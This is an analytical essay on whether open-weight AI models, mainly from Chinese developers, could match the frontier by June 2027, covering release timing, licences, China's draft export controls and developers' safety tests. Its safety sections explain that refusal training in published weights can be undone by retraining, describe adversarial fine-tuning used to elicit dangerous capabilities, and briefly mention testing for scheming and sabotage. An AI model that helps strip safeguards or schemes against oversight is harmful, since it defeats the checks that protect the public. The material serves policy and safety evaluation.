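Jie Tang, a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, argued in July 2026 that frontier AI should be as open as possible. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly went further and told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model. Both companies have published their recent flagships, and so has Moonshot, whose best model is closer to the frontier than theirs. If "opener leads" happens by June 2027, one of these three companies will most likely be responsible.

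### What the founders have said

In an internal memo that Bloomberg saw, Tang wrote that a select few shouldn't control frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name). He also argued that safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers.

This principle doesn't name a model or a date, and a cheap online service would satisfy it. Forkast notes that the Hugging Face page for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offers "technical access without borders", but that slogan accompanies weights Z.ai has already released and doesn't commit the company to releasing its next model's weights.

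Tang has been more specific about how good he wants the models to be. In a letter to all staff on July 11, he announced a two-year plan to prioritize basic model research over short-term revenue from applications. Forkast quotes its motto as "If you don't reach the summit, it's a failure."

After Elon Musk predicted that China could produce a model in the class of Claude Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027, Tang replied in June that it wouldn't take that long, according to a news aggregator's summary (2026) of a Tom's Hardware report. He was right by the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 when Kimi's weights came out in November. But Moonshot built that model, and Anthropic had released better ones by then.

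Liang's statement comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). The transcript dates the meeting to May 20. Huxiu warned that it hadn't checked the transcript against the recording, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. It also warned that software had transcribed the audio without separating the speakers, and that an AI had then tidied the text.

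In the transcript, as reported in the news site Phoenix's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek will open-source its strongest model too because he sees no benefit in keeping it closed. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), from Phoenix's finance channel, adds that he ruled out publishing a weaker version while keeping a stronger one inside the company. That would prevent DeepSeek from adopting Meta's policy of publishing older models and selling the newest.

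Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), which relies on the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports more cautiously that DeepSeek is "likely" to keep its top models open. If the transcript is accurate, though, Liang made a general promise that covers his company's best model. Mistral, which is much further from the frontier, is the only other developer to have promised as much.

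The promise is somewhat more believable because Liang made it to investors, who would usually rather hear that a company will charge for its best product. But part of his reasoning depends on DeepSeek's present size. He argued that small start-ups lack the resources to use its published models for frontier research, while big companies have the resources but are badly organised. DeepSeek sits at what he called the "sweet point" between them. It may not stay there, since it reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

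According to Phoenix, Liang also said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States. He hoped to cut the gap to six months or even three. Liang has made the firmest promise of any founder to publish his best model, but he didn't seem to expect it to be the best in the world soon.

### How soon the weights followed

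The table shows how long outsiders had to wait for the weights of four recent models.

| Model | First public access in 2026 | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 13 | About June 16 | About 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 10 | September 10 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days |

Dataconomy reported that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 first to paying subscribers of its coding service. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed on August 18 and is also open-weight.

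Moonshot set a date for each Kimi release and met it. But the promises each covered only one model, so they don't commit Moonshot to publishing the successor to K3.1 Pro.

These waits are short enough that a model that matched the frontier at launch would probably still match it when its weights came out. Based on FutureSearch's median of seven weeks in first place, a rival would overtake a new leader within 12 days about 16% of the time (1 − 2^(−12/49)), and within the 71 days Meta took to publish Muse Spark 1.2 about 63% of the time.

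DeepSeek linked to the weights of V4.1 Flash in its Chinese launch announcement (2026), as it had with a preview of V4 in the spring. Flash is an unusual flagship because it is the smallest model in a new family. It has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read each token and 16 billion to write one. But DeepSeek (2026) found that it outperformed the much older and more expensive V4 Pro, and began sending requests for V4 Pro to Flash "until V4.1-Pro launches".

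So anyone can download the weights of the best model DeepSeek sells. V4.1 Pro will be a better test of Liang's promise. In September, DeepSeek gave no launch date for it and didn't mention its weights. The model doesn't appear to have come out by early December. In early November, TechNode carried a report that DeepSeek also plans to train a V5 model on Huawei's chips.

Moonshot's best public model, K3.1 Pro, is open too, but the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while the published model solved 81%. Moonshot withheld the version that was better at hacking from its paying customers as well as the public.

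### Licences that charge the hosts

Moonshot's licence has become more restrictive. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes Kimi K2's July 2025 licence as the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Companies had to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product that had more than 100 million monthly users or brought in more than $20 million a month.

K3's licence keeps a similar rule and adds a more expensive one. Companies with revenue of more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3 as a cloud service. The essay *Kimi's tightrope*, on the blog Interconnected, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every company that resells models is above it. It predicts that Moonshot will get a share of the revenue from most of these agreements. Companies and researchers who run K3 internally still pay nothing.

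A hosting company that earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, could sell access to K2 without displaying the model's name, but it needs Moonshot's permission to sell access to K3.

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which is too large for most users to run themselves, so a licence that covers only hosts still covers most of the model's use. It should also be easier to enforce than the rule about displaying a name, because there are few large hosts and they have to advertise which models they offer. Lambert says almost no one follows the display rule.

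In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected an "open license" for K3.1 Pro. The model is K3 with more training, so I'd guess its terms for hosts are similar to K3's.

Moonshot had reasons both to publish its models' weights and to charge the companies that host them. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so few users that the company switched to publishing weights, according to Interconnected. After launching K3, Moonshot had so little computing power that it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. It therefore needed other companies to meet the demand. The agreements let Moonshot earn something from those companies, but also give American regulators a clearer transaction to block.

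DeepSeek treats hosts differently. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash under the plain MIT licence, which allows commercial use. GLM-5.2 has the same licence, according to Tech Buzz China. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek sets prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and that these prices are already too low for other hosts to make money. A developer that can undercut every other host doesn't need a licence to protect its model. Liang says his only worry about competitors who use the model is that they won't manage to get it running.

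Revenue sharing makes K3's licence less open, but K3 still counts as open-weight. The licence might even help openness if it earns Moonshot enough to keep publishing its best models.

### Alibaba and MiniMax

Alibaba has retreated more clearly from open weights. It has published many of its Qwen models. In 2025 it released Qwen3-235B-A22B under the Apache 2.0 licence but kept the larger Qwen3-Max on its own cloud. Interconnected describes this as China's leading cloud company experimenting with offering the most advanced Qwen only to its own customers. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba has enough computing power to serve a large market itself, so it gains less from letting other companies host its best model.

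In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has about 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Timewell. Timewell discusses it alongside open-weight models such as Kimi K3, but a preview doesn't include the weights, and Alibaba's record makes it hard to predict whether it will release them for a flagship that large. I'd treat any Qwen model as closed until its weights are on Hugging Face.

The best recent evidence about MiniMax is an official registration in October, which gave it and DeepSeek what a Chinese state-affiliated account called "open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax probably wouldn't have registered unless it wanted to keep releasing models abroad, but the registration doesn't oblige it to release its best model.

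### The quiet between August and November

On October 17, Lambert wrote that the industry was asking where Moonshot and Z.ai had been since Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 18. He called it "a very nuanced question" and put off answering it. Neither company seems to have given a public explanation.

Chinese developers had paused less than it seemed. Z.ai took 66 days to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and only 60 days had passed since GLM-5.3 when Lambert asked his question. Moonshot released K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, so it was roughly on its usual schedule. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash during the supposed pause. The Chinese companies probably looked slow because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing so much at the same time.

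Moonshot AI didn't release a new base model. It describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. To do this, it rebuilt its reinforcement learning system so it could train the model on hundreds of subjects at once. That work would take time at any company, and more at one short of chips.

I think normal development time and a shortage of computing power explain most of the pause, though regulation may also have contributed. Chinese officials had been discussing export controls on AI models since June, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro seven days after they published a draft of the rules. A company might well wait to find out whether it could legally publish its best model abroad. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all published weights between July and September, when the rules were even less certain.

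### China's draft export controls

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that China's Ministry of Commerce led with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options first discussed ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials also asked companies whether to stop overseas manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

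At the same time, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. His speech stated a principle but did not settle whether the government would let companies publish everything.

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies can't export or need a licence to export. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to the commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with the US, but the ministry says the proposal isn't aimed at any country.

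The controls apply to models above certain thresholds. An account on the messaging service WeChat that is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV listed three, which *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports in English:

- more than 10^26 operations of computing in training
- more than two trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

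The account presents these as alternatives, so a model would need to pass only one of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit but may well be under the computing limit. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. That is probably far more text than Moonshot used, although reinforcement learning adds to the number of operations.

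Any open-weight model that matched the public frontier would be among the world's ten most capable, whatever its size. The draft would therefore cover any Chinese model that brought about "opener leads".

But the draft would make such a release easy. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence. In most cases a company could report the release and go ahead at once. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wouldn't need a licence. Making chips abroad, which officials had considered banning in the summer, would also get an automatic licence.

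Companies could also keep selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because none of these moves the technology out of China. Installing the model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. Open weights therefore get better treatment than some private deals. A company might need an ordinary licence to install its model for a single overseas bank, but it would get a licence automatically if it gave the same model to everyone.

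According to the state-affiliated account, companies still couldn't export a model trained on "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't help, since it applies only to restricted technologies, not banned ones. The draft also bans exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. It is unclear when these rules would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

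The government would also learn of each release in advance, and it could stop granting automatic licences if it decided that Chinese models had become too valuable to give away. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the list. In CCTV's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), it says this will mean removing technologies that are no longer advanced, which would not include a frontier model.

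Part of the policy is already in force. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports they had already started. The rule covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which is essentially what publishing weights does. The registration form has fields for the recipient and the destination country, and it isn't obvious what a company should enter for weights that anyone can download.

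DeepSeek and MiniMax had nonetheless completed the process by October 22, according to the state-affiliated account, which didn't name the models they had registered. V4.1 Flash has far fewer than two trillion parameters and was already public, so DeepSeek may have been preparing to release a larger model, such as V4.1 Pro.

Moonshot, which the account didn't name, published K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule on November 4, nearly three weeks after the registration rule began. That is the best evidence so far that the rule doesn't prevent the release of China's most capable models. Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. The ministries don't appear to have published a final list by early December, so companies still have to register.

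## Safety conditions attached to publishing weights

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing its weights. Meta, OpenAI and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab have each written down how they decide whether a model is safe enough to publish. The models they have published so far met these conditions fairly easily, largely because they were less capable than the leading models at the time. The conditions would probably be much harder to meet for a leading model.

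### What a developer gives up

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguard that goes with them is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can undo that with further training. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A company that notices criminals using its closed model in a new way can respond that day, but the developer of an open-weight model might first hear about it from the police. Mistakes in the developer's safety tests are therefore permanent, and the tests also have to allow for better tools and training methods that people may invent later.

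In September 2026, OpenAI said that its closed Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. This restriction works only while OpenAI controls who uses which version, because anyone with the weights could try to unlock the restricted abilities.

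### Meta's thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes, works out how they might happen, and lists the abilities a model would need to help cause them. It considers skilled and unskilled attackers separately, since a model that teaches a beginner a lot may be of little use to an expert.

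Meta then assesses each model in stages. It records the model's expected capabilities and deployment plans, with open release as one option, and picks similar models for comparison. It usually tests a version without safeguards first. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to rate the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Meta adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Finally, one of the two officers approves the model or asks for more tests or safeguards.

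Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 evaluation report* places a model at the high level when its abilities "could substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophic scenarios. Meta can still deploy such a model once it has suitable safeguards. Safeguards for a closed model can include filters and monitoring, but those for an open-weight model have to withstand attempts to remove them. A high rating should therefore be a much bigger obstacle to publishing the weights.

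When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model had met the thresholds for release and that tests showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement didn't include results for a version with the safeguards removed, which would be more informative about an open-weight model. Meta also referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it may not have used the April thresholds.

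Publishing the full report after the weights is a poor choice. If an outside expert finds a serious mistake in a report on a closed model, the company can restrict the model, but after releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open, Meta could only correct the report.

Releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open was easy to justify in one respect, since stronger Chinese models were already available to download, but releasing those of Muse Wonder would be harder to justify. Kitson reported that Wang gave security as one reason for generally keeping Meta's most advanced technology closed, though Meta doesn't appear to have said that Muse Wonder failed a threshold.

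### Thinking Machines Lab's procedure

Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on July 31, 2026, soon after releasing the models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

It judges the model by which harmful tasks the model can do, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. Readiness depends on defences outside the model, such as organisations' ability to fix their software before attackers exploit it, or to catch an attack in progress. A model too dangerous to publish today could therefore become acceptable later without any change to its weights.

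The company proposes to widen access in stages. It could first offer a model through a monitored service, let customers retrain it on the company's computers, or give vetted defenders access. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It does not say how much evidence is enough.

The company tested Inkling on weapons and hacking, other harmful requests, and combinations of text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage, Scale AI at general misuse, and Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users. The company also retrained the models to find out how dangerous they could become.

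It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk "beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". Besides the model's abilities, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers more accessible.

A staged release is sensible for a dangerous model, but it makes the model less likely to match the frontier when its weights are published. If a developer took three months to move from monitored access to published weights, a rival would usually have released a better model by then.

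### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss. As *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains, tests of the model as released have a basic flaw, because a determined attacker can retrain it. OpenAI therefore tried to retrain the model as an attacker would, but more effectively.

OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking, where it trained on practice challenges. They compared it with other open-weight and closed models. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" level of danger in both areas.

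OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model hadn't reached High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It concluded that the release wouldn't, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. The comparison was cautious because OpenAI hadn't retrained the other models, which might have come even closer if it had.

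The evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. In October 2025, OpenAI applied the same result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* justifies this on the grounds that the new models were versions of gpt-oss retrained without additional data on biology or hacking.

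That reasoning doesn't extend to OpenAI's flagships. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model stayed below High even after OpenAI's own experts tried to make it dangerous. Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking before any attacker retrained it. By the 2025 standard, OpenAI couldn't publish Astra's weights, even though it has signed a letter defending open-weight models in general.

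| | Meta, April framework | Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling | OpenAI, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar models, its own and others' | Existing open-weight models | A fixed danger level and existing open-weight models |
| Dangerous abilities tested on | Usually a version without safeguards | The released models and retrained versions | Versions retrained to be dangerous |
| Condition for release | Sufficient safeguards for the remaining risk | No material added risk | Below High, and no significant advance in biology |

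### The marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI both relied partly on an argument about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. It has four premises:

1. A release does harm only if it lets people do damage that they couldn't have done without it.
2. People already have the open-weight models that other developers have published, and nobody can take those away.
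3. The added danger therefore depends on how much more the new model can do than the best of those.
4. If the difference is small, the benefits of publishing outweigh it.

This works well for a model like Inkling, because keeping it closed would have done little to stop a criminal who could download an equally useful model from Z.ai.

The same argument counts against publishing a leading model, because no equally good model is available to download. Kimi K3 did badly on government hacking tests in the summer. Publishing the weights of a top American model would have more than doubled the best score on those tests available to someone working without supervision.

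The result changes as open-weight models improve. By December, AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on its newest simulated networks. Publishing Mythos 5's weights would therefore add much less hacking ability now than it would have in June. The argument most favours "leader opens" when open-weight models have nearly caught up, which is also when such a release would matter least. It is more favourable to "opener leads", because a developer could approach the frontier through several releases that each add a little.

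The main weakness of a limit set relative to existing open-weight models is that each release can raise it. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten releases that each add four points would raise the score by 40 without breaking the rule. A careless developer could also publish a far more dangerous model, which would make similar releases acceptable for everyone else. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, would prevent this, but it would eventually require developers to withhold models no more dangerous than those people can already download.

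The answer also depends on which models count as already available. Criminals can try to trick a closed model into helping them, so comparing a new model only with open-weight ones may overstate what it adds. But the developer of a closed model can notice the misuse and cut off their access, and they can't retrain the model.

The difference is also hard to measure. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* treats worst-case and marginal risk as open research problems. The company wants to know how quickly safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. Without knowing this, a developer can't be sure that a small measured difference will stay small.

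### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing a model that is excellent at most tasks but bad at dangerous ones. To do this, the developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover, or train the finished model to resist tampering.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon from the training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

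This is a large improvement, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times the size of the models in the study, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. A well-funded attacker could also retrain for longer.

Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking ability is harder to remove. Its cuts to K3.1 Pro's training doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, but the model could still do about four in five. Moonshot's figures don't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore.

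The difference between the two subjects makes sense, because much of the danger in biology comes from specialised knowledge, which a developer can try to leave out. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and removing all of them would leave a model that few programmers wanted and that would not match the leading ones. Thinking Machines Lab is therefore most interested in removing dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, and it describes even this as an active research question.

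Amodei has called research on modular training promising. Hedlin argues that the United States is well placed to develop such methods because it has so many AI researchers and about 75% of the world's computing capacity. Hedlin also suggests sharing them with China, as America once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That would be worthwhile, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. But no published result shows that such a safeguard holds up in a frontier model.

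### Time for defenders, and too much control

Another way to make a release safer is to let defenders use the model before its weights are published. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have had. They would have no time to prepare if a leading model's weights were published on the day the model was first released.

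Defenders already seem short of time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants, which often can't replace old software quickly. A few weeks of early access would help these facilities less than it would help a browser developer. In biology, early access might hardly help at all, since a defence against a new virus can take years, as Amodei has pointed out.

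Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy has its own dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up one version of this argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that bad people will get open-weight models anyway and good people need them for defence. This is a strong argument against banning models that anyone can already download, but a weaker one for publishing the best model in the world, because most bad people won't have that model until someone publishes it.

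In the August essay published by Meta, Zuckerberg argues more broadly that AI's dangers don't justify leaving it under the control of very few people, because absolute power has a poor historical record of keeping anyone safe. He has a point, and safety tests tend to overlook it. Tests for weapons and hacking measure what a stranger could do with the weights, but not what a company or government could do if nobody else had anything comparable.

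However, a developer can spread power without publishing its best model immediately. An open-weight model a few months behind still gives people an alternative if a company raises its prices or cuts off their access. That may not be enough if a lead of a few months becomes decisive, as it could if AI takes over most AI research. This would strengthen both the case for publishing the best model and the case that it is too dangerous to publish.

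### The cryptography findings

The most recent example of AI companies withholding something dangerous involves research results, not weights. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure.

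These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so fixing a program won't remove them and people have to switch to different methods. The newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency, aren't affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

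Anthropic had been more open in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, which probably explains why Anthropic could publish them, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

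The two companies' December statement makes it hard to imagine either company publishing the weights of the unreleased models that found the weaknesses. Anyone with those weights could search for the weaknesses again in private, so there would be little point in keeping the methods secret. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, and an attacker with the weights could try to remove those safeguards. The statement doesn't mention open weights, however, or show that any public model could find the same weaknesses.

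Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and to move the most critical systems earlier. Many other organisations will probably take longer. If a developer applied Thinking Machines Lab's question about readiness to a model with these abilities, the answer would almost certainly be no until at least June 2027.

Secrecy may not last that long. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they urge everyone to switch quickly. Another developer could train a model with the same ability and publish it, perhaps without knowing about the ability, because few safety tests check whether a model can break cryptography that everyone believes to be sound.

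## Business incentives and laws that affect publication

US and EU law both allow a developer to publish the weights of a leading model, although EU law attaches conditions. The main obstacle is commercial, because a company with the best model can charge extra for access to it. A company that is behind often gains more by giving its model away.

### Why leaders sell and followers publish

According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. If Anthropic published the weights of its best Claude model, any cloud company could sell access to it without having paid to train it. Competition between these companies would push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

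Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for its customers, already processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. At that volume, charging an extra dollar per million tokens for a leading model would bring in $40 million a day. The average premium would be lower if most of the tokens were cheaper input tokens, but even ten cents per million would bring in about $1.5 billion a year.

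A leading developer that published its weights would keep some of its customers, since they also pay for reliability and for the software around the model. If publication cost a developer a tenth of its sales, Anthropic would lose $6.5 billion a year, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would lose $10 million. New users, a better reputation and free improvements from outside programmers could easily be worth $10 million to the start-up, but they would have to be worth 650 times as much to Anthropic to make up for its lost sales.

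Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, made a broader version of this argument in July in a much-discussed post about Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports his claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. A developer has to recover its heavy upfront training costs before a cheap equivalent appears. If free models catch up sooner, it has less time to do so, and investors put up less money for the next model. Scientific American reports that Ball also warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism".

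Ball's employer would benefit if people believed this, though Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes him as personally supportive of open models. The evidence so far is against the strong form of his claim. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were switching from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out, yet Anthropic's sales passed $65 billion. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the fear that AI will become a commodity, but they are less pessimistic about the leading companies than their finding about faster catch-up might suggest.

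However, those companies have had a few months' head start on each model, which a leader would lose if it published its best model on the first day. Ball's argument therefore explains why leaders keep their weights private better than it explains what open-weight models have done to investment.

He also points to Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. A company that sells access to its model needs enough chips to serve every customer, unless it publishes the weights and lets others do much of that work. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within three days of unveiling K3, so it gave up little by letting other companies serve them.

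A Chinese developer with plenty of chips would have one less reason to publish, as Alibaba's closed Qwen models suggest. American limits on chip sales may therefore be making Chinese models both weaker and more open. Dario Amodei wants stricter limits because, as he wrote in Anthropic's July statement, he thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, a Chinese developer that did get enough chips to lead might also be able to charge a premium for its model.

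### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, whoever owns the model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argues that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. A chip maker, a cloud company or an advertising company could in principle publish the world's best model and still earn money from its main business.

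Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. A rich company with another business is the obvious sponsor to pay for these.

But having another business hasn't been enough to make companies publish a leading model. Google has advertising, a cloud service and its own chips, but keeps Gemini closed. Meta earns its money from advertising, but is selling access to Muse Wonder. Amazon published Ergo, which is far behind Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, and publishing a model better than Claude would damage that investment.

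Nvidia has a similar problem because its largest customers include companies that buy chips to train and run closed models. If Nvidia gave away a model as good as theirs, those companies would have less money to spend on chips. Cheaper AI might bring in enough new chip customers to make up for this, but Nvidia would be taking a large risk with a very profitable business.

The best counterexample to the claim that companies keep their best models closed is Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B, its best model at the time. But that model was behind the leading models, and Meta didn't yet have much of a business selling access to models. A company with other income can afford to publish a model, but it may still want to sell it if customers will pay extra for it.

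A rich company in second place might also release its model's weights to hurt the leader, since a free model that is almost as good would force the leader to cut its prices. Meta was roughly in this position in October with Muse Wonder, but it chose to sell the model.

### Could a leader charge the hosts?

A licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, might let a leading developer publish its weights and still get paid. If hosts paid the developer a fifth of their sales, Anthropic would need them to sell $325 billion of access to Claude to replace $65 billion of its own sales.

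That overstates the difficulty, because hosts would also pay to run the model. If those costs equal half of Anthropic's sales, the company would need only $32.5 billion in fees, and hosts would have to sell about $163 billion to generate them. That is still two and a half times what Anthropic sells now, and competition would have lowered prices.

K3's licence also lets companies run the model internally for free. If Anthropic released a model on the same terms, its biggest customers could probably afford to run it themselves. The leading developers have little reason to experiment with such a licence at the moment. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, so both need to show that they can make money. Fees from hosts suit a company that is short of chips, such as Moonshot, much better than they suit OpenAI or Anthropic.

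### The July letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the open-weights letter led by Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which fitted the commercial argument. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

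The letter doesn't commit any of them to publishing anything. It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, a request that Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising.

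The letter's proposal would still leave business for the closed companies. Nvidia and the other signatories recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else.

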